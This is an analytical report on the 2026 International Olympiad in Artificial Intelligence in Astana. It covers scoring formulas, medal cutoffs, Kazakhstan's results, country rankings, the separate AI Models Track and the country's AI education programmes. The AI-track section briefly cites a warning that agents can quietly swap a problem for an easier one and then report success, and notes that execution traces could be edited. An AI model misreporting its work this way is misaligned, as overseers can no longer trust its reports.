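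Teams can prepare for some of these differences by randomly varying the slip, delay, camera angle and lighting between simulation runs, a method called domain randomisation. A program that succeeds under all these conditions is more likely to work on a real robot. But the method covers only the differences the team thought of, so it cannot replace time with the robot.

Repeated testing also matters, because a task with five steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A team that films one good run the evening before may believe its program is finished, then fail in front of the jury with the same code. Ten runs in a row would give a much better estimate of the success rate.

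Other robotics contests include the same step from simulation to machine. In JAXA's *The 6th Kibo Robot Programming Challenge* (2026), 13 student teams used their programs to control Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot on the International Space Station. The station has disturbances, such as airflow, that the simulation lacks. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes a contest for more experienced teams. A robotics company designed it around the concern that systems that do well in simulation may not do as well on physical robots. No report gives an Astana team's score both in simulation and on a physical robot, so it is impossible to tell how much the finalists' performance dropped between the two.

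### Who won the Team Challenge

According to Safin, New Zealand won the Best Demonstration Award for the best performance in the robotics competition, Hong Kong won an award for the most creative robot design, and Brazil won one for the best use of AI in robotics. Safin gives no ranking, though New Zealand's award sounds like first place. The 2025 rules had trophies for first, second and third place in the Team Challenge, and it is unclear whether the three awards Safin lists replaced those trophies or were given in addition to them.

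Safin also says the challenge brought students together in "international teams". This probably means teams from different countries, since each award went to a single country or territory and the 2025 rules had each team's members sit and work together. Kazakhstan was not among the three winners, but either of its two teams may have reached the final, as the reports do not list the ten finalists.

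## Scoring the tasks, awarding medals and reading the results

A student's medal at the IOAI depends on the sum of six task scores, each out of 100. The six problems in Astana were too different for their raw results to be added together. According to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team has been …* (2026), students in the first round worked with audio, controlled robots in a virtual environment and searched for words by meaning. In the second round, they had to fool an image-recognition model, detect machine-written text and generate versions of the olympiad's logo. A raw result of 0.8 could be excellent on one of these problems and poor on another, so the organisers convert every result to a common scale.

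### From a raw result to points

The formula comes from IOAI's 2025 rules, and the organisers may have adjusted it for Astana:

score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (reference best − baseline)

Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 0.60, the reference best is 0.90 and a student reaches 0.81. The score is:

100 × (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 70

The reference best is the best raw result of any contestant or 90% of the result of a near-optimal solution by the Scientific Committee, whichever is higher. If the committee's solution reaches 0.95 and the best contestant reaches 0.90, the reference best is 0.90, because 90% of 0.95 is only 0.855. The committee's result matters when every contestant does poorly. If the best contestant reached only 0.75, the reference best would be 0.855, and that contestant would get 59 points instead of 100.

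A student's score can therefore change because of what someone else does. If another contestant raises the best result from 0.90 to 0.95, the same 0.81 is worth only 60 points. This can even change which of two students finishes ahead:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result on the first task | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Points on the first task if the best is 0.90 | 70 | 40 |
| Points on the first task if the best is 0.95 | 60 | 34 |
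| Points on another task | 40 | 68 |
| Total if the best is 0.90 | 110 | 108 |
| Total if the best is 0.95 | 100 | 102 |

The third contestant's improvement cuts A's lead on the first task from 30 points to 26, which no longer makes up for B's 28-point lead on the second. A reference fixed in advance would prevent this, but the committee would have to guess how well the best students could do. AI systems that attempted the same problems had their own scale and ranking, according to IOAI (2026), so a strong AI result could not lower a student's score.

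The formula also magnifies the effect of luck when the baseline and the best result are close together. If the baseline is 0.90 and the best result is 0.92, a tenth of a percentage point is worth 5 points. With 1,000 test examples, luck typically moves an accuracy of 91% by about 0.9 percentage points either way, or 45 points; with 100,000 examples, it would be about 4.5 points. All contestants face the same examples, so some of that luck cancels out when two students are compared, but often not all of it. Organisers of a national final who copy the formula should therefore choose tasks where the best result is likely to be well above the baseline, or use very large test sets.

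The winner in Beijing, Krzysztof Rojek of Poland, scored 542.05 points, according to Do It in Poland's *Polish Students Dominate International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He averaged about 90 points per task, which means he was close to the top of the scale on almost every problem, but the score doesn't measure what share of the test examples his models got right. Reports from Astana give the leading students' places but not their points.

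### Who gets a medal

About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3. Under the 2025 rules, the gold cutoff is the highest score that gives gold to at least one-twelfth of contestants. The silver cutoff is the highest score that gives at least a quarter of contestants silver or gold, and the bronze cutoff is the highest score that gives at least half of them a medal. If one of these shares isn't a whole number of students, it rounds up. Students who tie at a cutoff all get the better medal.

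The count includes everyone who took part on at least one day of the Individual Contest. It excludes the GAITE entrants, whose own awards follow the same proportions. The Beijing figures confirm this. The olympiad awarded 142 medals there, half the 284 Individual Contest participants reported by Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025). Half of all 310 students would have been 155.

For Astana, the number to use is therefore the 440 contestants in the Individual Contest and not the overall total of 466:

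| Contestants counted | Gold | Silver | Bronze | All medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 (Beijing, awarded) | 24 | 47 | 71 | 142 |
| 440 (Astana, calculated) | 37 | 73 | 110 | 220 |
| 466 (Astana, if GAITE had counted) | 39 | 78 | 116 | 233 |

No report gives the number of medals awarded in Astana or the points needed for each colour. If the 2025 rules still applied and nobody tied, gold went to the top 37 students, silver to those in places 38 to 110 and bronze to those in places 111 to 220.

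Mixing up the two totals also distorts comparisons between years. AI Alliance reports that the number of students grew by 64%, which is the increase from 284 to 466. That compares everyone in Astana with only the Individual Contest students in Beijing. The olympiad as a whole grew by 50% (from 310 students to 466), and the Individual Contest grew by 55% (from 284 to 440).

### Honourable mentions and appeals

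A student without a medal receives an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half the contestants scored higher. In a field of 440, someone who came 150th on the first day and 330th on the second would probably miss a medal but get a mention.

The number of mentions depends on how closely contestants' scores on the two days correlate. *IOI vs CF performance* (Arpa, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.804 between the two days' scores at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. If the IOAI is similar and scores follow a bell curve, about 10% of contestants finish in the lower half overall but in the upper half on one day. That would be about 45 students in Astana, so roughly 60% of contestants would have received a medal or a mention.

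Under the 2025 rules, only the team leader can appeal a student's score. The International Jury decides the appeal, sometimes after meeting the leader and the student. The score can go down as well as up, and the jury does not accept a second appeal on the same issue. If an appeal raises the best result on a task, everyone else may lose points on that task.

After the 2025 contest, leaders received their own students' raw and normalised scores on paper. That is enough for a basic check on a task without subtasks. Suppose the baseline is 0.60 and a student with a raw result of 0.81 has 60 points. The reference best must then be:

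0.60 + (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.95

A teammate with a raw result of 0.74 should have 40 points, so if the sheet shows 45, the leader has good reason to question the score. Leaders in Astana had to do this quickly, because the second round ended at 15:00 on 6 August and the closing ceremony was the next day.

### The results in Astana

Artem Gorokhov of Russia won the Individual Contest, ahead of Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China, according to Казахстанская правда. Beketov was the first student from Kazakhstan to finish in the top three. In Beijing, Rojek had finished ahead of two students from Singapore, Kieran Chai and Wang Jiayu.

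DKNews.kz lists the medals of Kazakhstan's eight students in 2026, and Astana Hub those of the previous year's team:

| Student | Beijing, 2025 | Astana, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dauzhan Beketov | Bronze | Gold (2nd place) |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Gold | Gold |
| Abu Kanabek | Gold | Silver |
| Alem Amenov | – | Silver |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Gold | Bronze |
| Ulugbek Usmanov | – | Bronze |
| Islamnur Khusainov | – | Bronze |
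| Dinmukhammed Yntykbay | – | Bronze |

The four members of the 2025 team who did not return had won a silver (Talim Aushakhman), two bronzes (Timur Shakuov and Sultanbek Sary) and an honourable mention (Batyr Erdenov). Kazakhstan's total went from three golds, one silver and three bronzes in 2025 to two golds, two silvers and four bronzes in 2026.

### How stable the results are

Of the four students who competed in both years, one had a better medal result, one won the same medal and two had worse results. Medal colours are a crude measure, though, and comparing the students' places gives a different result.

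Kanabek could have gone from gold in Beijing to silver in Astana with almost the same performance relative to the field, if he was near the cutoff both times. The last gold medal in Beijing went to 24th place out of 284, and the first silver in Astana went to about 38th out of 440. Both are just inside the top 9%.

Kassymkhan dropped further, from the top 24 in Beijing to about 111th or lower in Astana. Beketov rose from a bronze in Beijing, somewhere between 72nd and 142nd place, to second place a year later in a larger field.

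If scores on the two days correlated at 0.804, as in the informatics olympiad, the reliability formula for a two-day total would give 0.89, so about a ninth of the variation in scores would come from luck. That would be enough to change many medals. For example, a student whose real level is in the middle of the silver range would have about a 14% chance of gold and a 14% chance of bronze or nothing.

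On the same assumptions, luck would typically change a student's total by about 0.47 standard deviations from one year to the next, even if their ability relative to the field stayed the same. Kassymkhan fell by at least 0.7 standard deviations, one and a half times the typical change, which bad luck alone could explain. Beketov rose by about two standard deviations or more, over four times the typical change. Luck alone is a poor explanation for that, so he had very probably improved a great deal. The other possibility is that something went badly wrong in Beijing, such as a submission that crashed, since a bell curve does not account for such accidents.

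Some decline among the three gold medallists was to be expected, because students who win gold are, on average, both good and a little lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next year. A selector who counts on all of last year's gold medallists to win gold again will usually be wrong.

EUROAI was no better as a forecast, since Isatai finished behind Kanabek and Khusainov there in July but ahead of both in Astana. A longer record may be more useful. Arpa found that students' ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, had a correlation of 0.813 in absolute value with their places at the informatics olympiad. This is about as strong as the correlation between results on the olympiad's two days. A rating combines results from many contests, so good and bad days partly cancel out. No comparable figures exist for the IOAI, where a competitive programming rating would probably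 predict less. CPFED could collect its own figures by recording every candidate's results at each final, camp and regional contest.

The team's result was steadier than its members' results. Kazakhstan earned 14 points in both years, counting three for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze. Individual luck tends to average out over eight students, although an exact match is partly a coincidence.

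### What eight medals out of eight can prove

DKNews.kz presents the 100% medal rate as a sign that every student selected for the team achieved an international-level result. One way to test that claim is to ask how often a team with no special strength would do the same. Half of all contestants win medals, so eight contestants picked at random would all win one with a probability of:

0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

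Chance is therefore a poor explanation for Kazakhstan's result, even allowing for the number of teams that could have had a lucky run. If 30 countries had each sent eight random contestants, the expected number of perfect records would be 0.12. At least three teams had perfect records in Astana: Russia, Poland and Kazakhstan.

Random contestants are a weak comparison, however, because many countries are new to the olympiad and have little training to offer. In Beijing, 14 delegations with a total of 52 students won no medals. Among the remaining students, 61% won medals, and eight chosen at random would all win medals about once in 51 tries. Excluding delegations because they won nothing overcorrects, but a perfect record is still unlikely to be luck.

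So the team was clearly better than the average of the field. It is much harder to tell how much better:

| Each student's chance of a medal | Chance that all eight win one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 69% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

A team whose students each had an 80% chance of a medal would win eight about once in six attempts. The result makes an average chance much below 70% implausible, but is consistent with anything from 70% to near certainty. The table also treats the students' chances as independent, although they shared coaches and camps. If the training happened to cover the right topics, it helped all eight at once, which makes a perfect record a little more likely than the table shows.

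Fifteen of Kazakhstan's 16 entries over the two olympiads won a medal, and the other earned an honourable mention. Four students competed in both, so this is weaker evidence than results from 16 different students would be, but including the previous year makes it less likely that Kazakhstan had one lucky year.

The gold medals are weaker evidence of strength. Eight contestants picked at random would win two or more golds about 14% of the time. They would win seven or more, as Russia's team did, about once in five million tries. Apart from Beketov's second place, Kazakhstan's team stands out for having no weak member. Half of its students won bronze, while Russia and Poland had only one bronze between them.

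### How country tables change with the counting rule

DKNews.kz puts Kazakhstan sixth in an unofficial table without explaining how the table ranks countries. The usual method counts golds first, then uses silvers and bronzes to break ties. Other methods count all medals equally or give points for each colour. The method greatly affects the rank of a team with many bronzes.

Several countries have reported their medals from Astana. Russia won seven golds and a bronze. Poland won four golds and four silvers and came third behind Russia and China, according to Polskie Radio. Iran won four medals, according to Press TV's *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kyrgyzstan won a gold and a silver, according to Kabar's *Кыргызстандык окуучулар ЖИ боюнча эл аралык олимпиадада 2 медаль жеңди* (2026), and TÜBİTAK reports three silvers for Türkiye.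 All four students from the Philippines won medals, one silver and three bronzes, according to AlphaGalileo.

| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | All medals | Points (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Iran | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
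| Philippines | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table ranks countries by gold medals first and leaves out those whose full results are missing from the reports, including China. Kazakhstan's eight medals would put it joint first in the world by total medals, because no country can enter more than eight students. Its result can therefore be reported as "sixth" or "first", depending on the ranking method.

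The order of the last three rows depends on the ranking rule. Kyrgyzstan leads if golds count first, the Philippines if all medals count equally, and Türkiye if points decide. None of these orders is wrong, but a ministry that can choose the rule after seeing the results can usually find one that favours its own team.

The Beijing results allow a fuller comparison. Every country in this table had eight contestants, and "=" marks a shared place among all countries:

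| Country | Gold, silver, bronze | Rank, gold first | Rank, all medals | Rank, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6, 1, 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 |
| Poland | 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 3= | 2= |
| India | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 8= | 4= |
| Kazakhstan | 3, 1, 3 | 4= | 3= | 4= |
| Vietnam | 3, 1, 3 | 4= | 3= | 4= |
| Singapore | 2, 5, 0 | 6 | 3= | 2= |
| Romania | 1, 4, 3 | 7 | 1= | 4= |

Russia ranks first under every rule. Depending on the rule, India ranks from third to eighth and Romania from first to seventh. Kazakhstan's rank hardly changes because its medals were spread fairly evenly between gold and bronze.

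In 2025 Astana Hub used yet another rule, counting only gold medals, which tied Kazakhstan for second place with Poland, India and Vietnam. Vietnam won the same medals as Kazakhstan, but VOVWORLD's *Vietnam among top four nations at the 2025 International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* put it in the top four. That may refer to Vietnam's fourth place in the Team Challenge as well as to its medals.

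Kazakhstan was fourth in 2025 when countries are ranked by golds, with the other medals as tie-breakers, so it probably fell only two places in 2026. The two Kazakh announcements imply a larger fall, from second to sixth. The country's points stayed the same, and it won one more medal.

Russia's claim to a third title in a row also depends on what counts as a title. IOAI (2025) explains that it replaced the team medals of 2024 with individual ones partly to reflect each participant's abilities more accurately. IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* lists a team called Letovo, the name of a school in Moscow, in first place in the Scientific Round with 99 points, ahead of a Polish team with 76. Letovo came tenth in the Practical Round but first in a set of special awards for exceptional performance, which is probably the basis for the claim.

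### Allowing for team size

Many countries send only one team of four and can therefore win at most four medals. The 440 contestants in Astana came from 95 countries, so at least 15 countries must have sent more than four students, but most countries probably did not.

Dividing points by the number of contestants seems like an easy way to adjust for team size. In Beijing, Indonesia's four students won three silvers and a bronze, worth seven points, while Kazakhstan's eight students earned 14. The two countries were therefore level on points per contestant, although Indonesia was far below Kazakhstan in the gold-first table.

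But averages are unfair to countries that send a second team. A country's fifth to eighth students are normally weaker than its first four, so including them lowers the average even when they win medals. Kazakhstan's best four in Beijing won three golds and a silver, or 11 points compared with Indonesia's 7. A country that cared only about its average would send just one team, and that would be a bad reason to deny four students the experience.

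Comparing each country's four best students avoids both problems. Using their total scores instead of their medals would be better still, because 38th place and 110th place earn the same medal. The 2025 rules require IOAI to publish the scoreboard, which is enough for this comparison. The comparison would still measure only a country's best few students, so a country with one excellent school could beat another that teaches machine learning well in hundreds of ordinary schools.

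## AI systems on the students' tasks

IOAI also opened the six Astana problems to AI systems in a separate competition called the AI Models Track, or IOAI². The track was new in 2026 and had its own ranking. Entrants did not need to travel, because the systems ran on their owners' computers.

### Who could enter

Each entry was an AI system, which IOAI's FAQ defines as a model, the software that lets it write and run code (the harness), and the method for organising its work. The parts around the model can greatly affect the score. Cohere's *The IOL-AI Challenge* reports that the winner of a similar contest, which used linguistics puzzles and small models, scored 19.8 with the same model that had scored 9.4 in the organisers' best baseline. A model's place in a ranking of such entries therefore depends partly on the engineers who built the rest of the system.

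Registration opened on 1 June. IOAI's rules for the track give 15 July as the deadline, but the FAQ gives 27 July. The FAQ is probably more recent, as IOAI had reserved the right to update the rules before the event.

Each organisation could enter up to three systems, at most one of which could be closed to the public. The first system was free, and sponsors of IOAI could enter two for free. Each further system cost 25,000 euros, about as much as 16 countries together would have paid to enter their first teams at the early rate.

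Each organisation could enter up to three systems, but in a company with more than 500 employees, each unit under its own vice-president counted as a separate organisation. A company with four such units could therefore have entered 12 systems. More entries give a company more chances of finishing first by luck, so an announced win is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the company entered.

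### Six hours without human help

IOAI planned to release the three problems on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, when the students' round began. Registered entrants could not pass them on. The timing meant that no system could have trained on the problems beforehand. Entrants could practise as much as they liked on the problems from Beijing, which had long been public under IOAI's open licence.

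A human operator started the system with a short prompt written by IOAI. The system then had six hours to read the problems, write code, test it on its owner's hardware and submit it to Kaggle, which ran every entrant's code on the same kind of machine with one graphics processor. It could submit up to 50 times per problem, and IOAI wanted each run to take less than 30 minutes. Twelve consecutive half-hour runs would fill the six hours, so a system could approach 50 submissions only if its programs ran much faster or Kaggle ran several at once.

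The operator could watch but not correct, debug or improve anything. The operator could restart a failed connection to an outside service and, if the system stopped by itself, enter a second standard prompt telling it to continue. Some models would need that prompt often. On 13 of 18 programming problems in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Claude Sonnet 5 used up its whole output allowance on reasoning before writing any code, and the harness had to make it continue.

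These restrictions support the claim that the system worked alone for six hours, but "no human help" describes only that session. Throughout June and July, engineers could write detailed prompts and tune the harness on the 2025 problems, as long as they declared the human-written parts. This is not obviously unfair, since students get coaching too.

The equal time limit also hides unequal resources:

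| | Students | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six hours for three problems | Six hours for three problems |
| Submissions per problem | No limit stated in 2025 | 50 |
| Internet | A few permitted sites in 2025 | Apparently allowed if declared |
| Help | One small chatbot in 2025 | Several agents, apparently allowed if declared |
| Hardware for trying out ideas | The same for everyone | Whatever the entrant could afford |

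Running all final programs on one standard processor limits the solutions themselves, but not the computing used to find them. A hundred copies of an agent working in parallel do 600 hours of work in a six-hour session. IOAI therefore expected entrants to publish each system's cost in dollars, the amount of text it read and wrote, and the time it needed to improve a solution. It also wanted to use these figures to rank systems that tied on quality. A school hoping to use the same system would need to know whether a gold cost $40 or $40,000.

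After each session, the system had 30 minutes to write a short technical report on each of the three problems. IOAI intended to publish these reports, and they could be good teaching material because they show which ideas a system tried and in what order. But they are the system's own account of its work. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that an agent can appear to succeed after misreading a problem or quietly replacing it with an easier one. Its report would then contain the same mistake, so a coach should run the code before teaching from the report.

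### A ranking without scores

IOAI normalised the AI systems' results against the best AI result on each problem, then ranked the systems by percentile, the share of entrants each one beat. It planned to publish the percentiles but not the scores.

Percentiles are easy to understand and keep one odd task from dominating the result. They also conceal how good the whole field is. Suppose the baseline on a task has an accuracy of 0.60 and the best student reaches 0.90, which earns 100 points on the students' scale. Here are two invented fields of three AI systems:

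| Place among AI systems | Accuracy, strong field | Points on students' scale | Accuracy, weak field | Points on students' scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.96 | 120 | 0.72 | 40 |
| 2nd | 0.84 | 80 | 0.66 | 20 |
| 3rd | 0.72 | 40 | 0.63 | 10 |

The published table would look the same whether the winner was well ahead of every student, as in the strong field, or far behind the best student, as in the weak field.

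The awards also don't show how the systems compare with the students. IOAI did not say what share of systems would get gold, silver and bronze. If it used the students' proportions and 12 eligible systems took part, six would win medals, whether all 12 beat the best student or all scored below the average one.

Under the rules, only IOAI could officially compare AI systems with the students, and only "in bounded form", a phrase it does not define. This may mean a statement such as "the best system reached gold level", which would cover any result from 37th place to a score far above any student's.

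The restriction spares the students headlines about losing to a machine and keeps companies from using a children's contest as advertising. IOAI lists among the track's principles that AI models will "never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". But the percentile table does not show whether a system beat all 440 students, which is what most people would want to know.

Other olympiads have compared AI systems with students more directly. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, an OpenAI system worked under the students' limits of five hours and 50 submissions. It would have come sixth among the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. No student lost a medal because of the comparison.

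Outsiders can make their own comparison for the IOAI once they have the problems and data, which the organisers promised to release within six weeks of the contest. They would run a publicly available model under the same time limit, score its answers on the test data and convert the result to the students' scale, which requires the baseline's raw result and the reference best for each problem. They would also need a model that finished training before 4 August, because a newer one's training data may include published solutions.

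### Checks, secrets and pseudonyms

Each organisation was to see its percentiles within 24 hours of a session. It then had 48 hours to decide whether to appear under its own name and have the result checked, or to use a pseudonym and give up any award.

An organisation that chose to be checked had to submit execution traces, which are complete records of both sessions. IOAI asked for the content and time of every model input and output, the tools the model used, the results of running its code, the work of any helper agents and all prompts written by people. If an engineer had stepped in to fix a bug, the jury might find in the traces an instruction that did not come from IOAI or code that no model had written.

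But entrants make the record on their own computers, so a determined cheat could edit it. Awards therefore went only to systems whose results the jury could reproduce. This ruled out models that the public could not use, though they still got a percentile for reference. Reproducing a result is a stronger check than reading the record, but it is imperfect because a language model rarely solves a problem in exactly the same way twice, and a company can change a public model between August and the day of the check.

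Under this condition, the gold award may not go to the best system. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 university programming finals solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), it combined the public GPT-5 with an experimental model. A system like that could have placed first on IOAI's track without receiving an award.

The traces are confidential because they may contain trade secrets, and only the jury members assigned to a check can read them. Each entrant could also nominate a representative to the jury. Neither the rules nor the FAQ includes a ban on these representatives checking a rival's traces. IOAI may have avoided such assignments anyway, but a written ban would be easy to add.

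Pseudonyms make companies more willing to enter, because a poor result will not be publicly linked to them. They also distort what the public sees. If ten systems compete and the bottom four hide their names, every company named in the table is in the top six. IOAI limited this distortion by banning withdrawals once a system had taken part, so hidden systems still count towards everyone else's percentile and readers can see how many there were.

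IOAI described the prize in its rules as a certificate, sent separately from the main ceremony, but in its FAQ as an official IOAI medal and an invitation to speak at a symposium.

### No published results

The rules allowed three weeks from 10 August for further submissions, then up to three more for a technical report, the jury's review and the Board's approval, so the results were due by about 21 September. By early December, no list of entrants, awards or costs had been found, nor any official comparison with the students. IOAI may have posted a table that no newspaper reported.

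The number of entrants is unknown. Before registration closed, IOAI wrote that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest, but the interest form was not binding. The Times of Central Asia described the track on 5 August, between the two sessions, but did not name any competitors. The organisers of the linguistics contest, by contrast, reported that 46 teams made 731 submissions.

Until IOAI publishes something, nobody should cite the track as evidence that AI systems can or cannot do the students' problems.

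### How well AI systems build models

Vals AI has tested models on another contest, the informatics olympiad. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on three years of its problems. The companies trained these models before the 2026 problems came out, so the models could not have memorized published solutions to them. In mathematics, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on the 2026 international olympiad, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad (2026).

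These results make it likely that AI systems would do well at the IOAI, but its problems differ from informatics problems. In informatics, a program either meets the requirements or fails. An IOAI problem usually has no perfect score, and the contestant has to choose which of many possible improvements to try, with time for only a few dozen runs.

None of these results tests that skill directly. Open research problems also require choosing between many possible approaches, and AI agents are improving rapidly on long scientific tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues. They cite a computer-checked resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite an AI system that solved, on its own, four open questions from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures.

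AI systems' success in mathematics may not carry over fully to the IOAI. A computer can check each step of a proof, but it cannot confirm that a trained model is the best possible. A contest round also lasts only six hours. Still, systems that solve open research problems are unlikely to do badly against teenagers on problems from a syllabus written for school students.

If AI agents keep improving rapidly, results from one August will soon be out of date, which is a good reason for IOAI to publish them quickly next time.

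Zhang and colleagues also describe single agent sessions as unreliable on hard problems, because an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. They instead run several sessions with different jobs. One writes a solution and another reviews it, and shared notes supply knowledge the model lacks. Their final check uses computer-verified proofs, which most machine-learning tasks do not allow. The nearest equivalent for those tasks is to test the solution on labelled data that the solving agent has never seen.

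### What AI help students may use

The rules for students are far stricter, but they have allowed some use of AI. In May 2025, IOAI announced that contestants in Beijing could use ChatGPT 4o to improve their code, find bugs and answer questions. It banned DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model built for longer reasoning, and anything more advanced, because it considered them too powerful for the contest's educational aims. By August the IOAI rules listed the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead, with a cap on the length of each query.

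The 4,000-token cap matters almost as much as the choice of model. A 200-line program takes up around 2,000 tokens, so a student could paste one in with an error message, but probably not with the full problem statement and the baseline as well. The student had to work out which part of the program was at fault before asking about it, which is a large part of the skill the contest tests.

A small assistant like this helps most with errors that have little to do with machine learning, such as a misplaced bracket. It also gives everyone the same help, which is fairer than a ban that some contestants find ways around. But students who write good English may get better answers from it.

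Since the rule for Astana is unclear, students preparing for 2027 should practise both ways, without any assistant and with a weak one.

Organisers who want to copy the idea have to decide how strong an assistant to allow. A named model is a poor limit because models improve so quickly. A "compact" model from late 2026 may well be stronger than the DeepSeek model that IOAI considered excessive in 2025. It would be better to test the assistant on the draft problems before the contest, under the same cap, with an adult pasting in its answers and adding no ideas. If it earns enough points for a medal, the organisers need a weaker assistant or harder problems.

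### Whether the contest has lost its point

Months of training for olympiad problems can look like a waste if a machine can solve them in an afternoon. It used to be easy to answer that machines write the code while people decide what is worth trying. That answer is much weaker now that AI systems solve open research problems on their own.

The usual reply is that people still play in chess tournaments and care who wins, even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Students in Astana likewise competed for medals against other students, so Dauzhan Beketov's second place would be the same achievement if every system on the AI Models Track had scored higher.

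The comparison with chess settles the question of medals, but countries don't fund chess teams because they need people to calculate moves. IOAI, by contrast, describes national AI olympiads as a way to educate young people and encourage them to become leaders in the field. The olympiads can do this only if the training is useful to people who will work with AI systems more capable than they are.

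There is a decent case that learning to train models is still worthwhile. For at least some years, someone will have to judge whether an agent's model works, and a person who has never trained one can only trust the agent's report. Students and agents make some of the same mistakes, such as misreading the metric or accidentally solving an easier problem. A student who once reported 96% because of leaked data, and then found the leak, knows what to look for when an agent reports 96%.

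This argument gets weaker as AI systems become better at checking each other, and nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving 50 former contestants and 50 other good mathematics students the same ten agent-built solutions, four of them with a hidden fault, and counting how many faults each group finds. If the former contestants did no better, the olympiad's claim to prepare people for this work would be doubtful.

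Chess also survived because organisers keep computers away from the board. AI has harmed contests where organisers can't do this. LakeCTF, a university contest in computer security, bans all generative AI, including automatic code completion. Its organisers write in *The no-LLM policy* that the best strategy had become improving one's AI agents instead of learning the subject, and that beginners lose the will to learn when others solve a challenge with a single request to a chatbot. On the programming site Codeforces, MikeMirzayanov's *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) limited AI during contests but accepted it as a help in learning.

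For the IOAI, the chess argument therefore works well in the hall in Astana but badly in the online rounds that lead there. Most students never get past the online round, including about 460 of the 500 applicants in Kazakhstan. If AI-assisted entries pushed some of them out, a final without cheating does little for them, so an organiser worried about the contest's purpose should fund supervision of the early rounds first.

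According to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026), Shao Zixi, who came third in Astana, called the contest an important milestone but not the destination, and said that a subject at the frontier cannot stop at competitions.

The organisers have not changed the basic format in response to AI. The IOAI's 2027 call for tasks has the same at-home round and the same two individual contests. The Team Challenge would be a good place to experiment, because its form changes every year and it does not affect the medals. Teams could get a strong AI system and a set of its solutions, some faulty, and earn points for each fault they find and repair.

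## What Kazakhstan gains from the selection and from hosting

At the opening ceremony in Astana, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev linked the olympiad to his wider plans for the country. He recalled his 2025 goal of turning Kazakhstan into "a full-fledged digital state" within three years, or by 2028, *Vremya* reports. The government had also declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence.

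Tokayev did not say in the speech how to judge whether a state is fully digital. He cited Kazakhstan's 24th place among 193 countries in the United Nations e-government index, but The Times of Central Asia attributes that rank to the country's digital public services, which are different from teaching people to build AI.

### Targets and results so far

The largest training programme, AI-Sana, aims to reach 650,000 university students. The latest figures are from September, when Pokidaev (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan AI Training Expands Nationwide as Programs Scale Up* that more than 100,000 students had completed advanced training and received over 703,000 certificates between them. One student can earn several certificates, so a total above 650,000 does not mean the programme has reached its target.

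By Pokidaev's account, each of these students holds about seven certificates. *AI-Sana создает экосистему будущего* (2026), in the state newspaper Казахстанская правда, instead attributes some 697,000 certificates to a first, basic stage and places nearly 90,000 students in a second stage on starting AI businesses. If that is right, the certificates cover far more than 100,000 people, but neither article gives the number. If each student holds one certificate, AI-Sana has already passed its target; if each holds three, about 230,000 students have taken a basic course, just over a third of the target.

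Students have also proposed more than 22,000 AI projects, of which 515 (2.3%) are in testing or in use. One of them, built by students at Satbayev University, monitors people during online tests and now has more than 180,000 users. It could be useful to CPFED, and AI Olymp's online round would be an obvious place to try it.

Other programmes have published both a target and a result:

| Programme | Target or plan | Latest figure |
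|---|---|---|
| AI-Sana, university students | 650,000 | More than 100,000 through advanced training |
| Qazaq AI Research University, first intake | 600 | 525 |
| TUMO Astana, free centre for ages 12–18 | 5,000 by the end of 2026 | 2,376 |
| AI pilot in small rural schools | 500 schools | 10 due to start in September 2026 |

The new university, known as QAIRU, filled 388 of its 400 bachelor's places but only 32 of its 100 master's places. The government also wants to train a million people in AI skills over five years, according to The Astana Times' *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (2026).

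Almost all of these figures count people who enrolled in or finished a course. One exception is Pokidaev's finding that 57 participants in Tomorrow School, a free 18-month programming course for adults, have found jobs in information technology. The school now has 493 students, but dividing 57 by 493 would not give a success rate, because some of the 57 may have already left the school and many of the 493 have only just started.

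None of this explains the eight medals. AI-Sana teaches university students, and QAIRU and the rural pilot were due to open in September, after the olympiad. The Alem.ai centre opened in October 2025, and gov.kz's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited the International Artificial Intelligence Center Alem.ai* lists training there in 11 areas, from programming and robotics to filmmaking and digital music. There are no reports that the team trained there before the contest. The medals came from an older system of selective schools, programming contests and camps, although DKNews.kz calls sixth place a benchmark for the country's AI education system.

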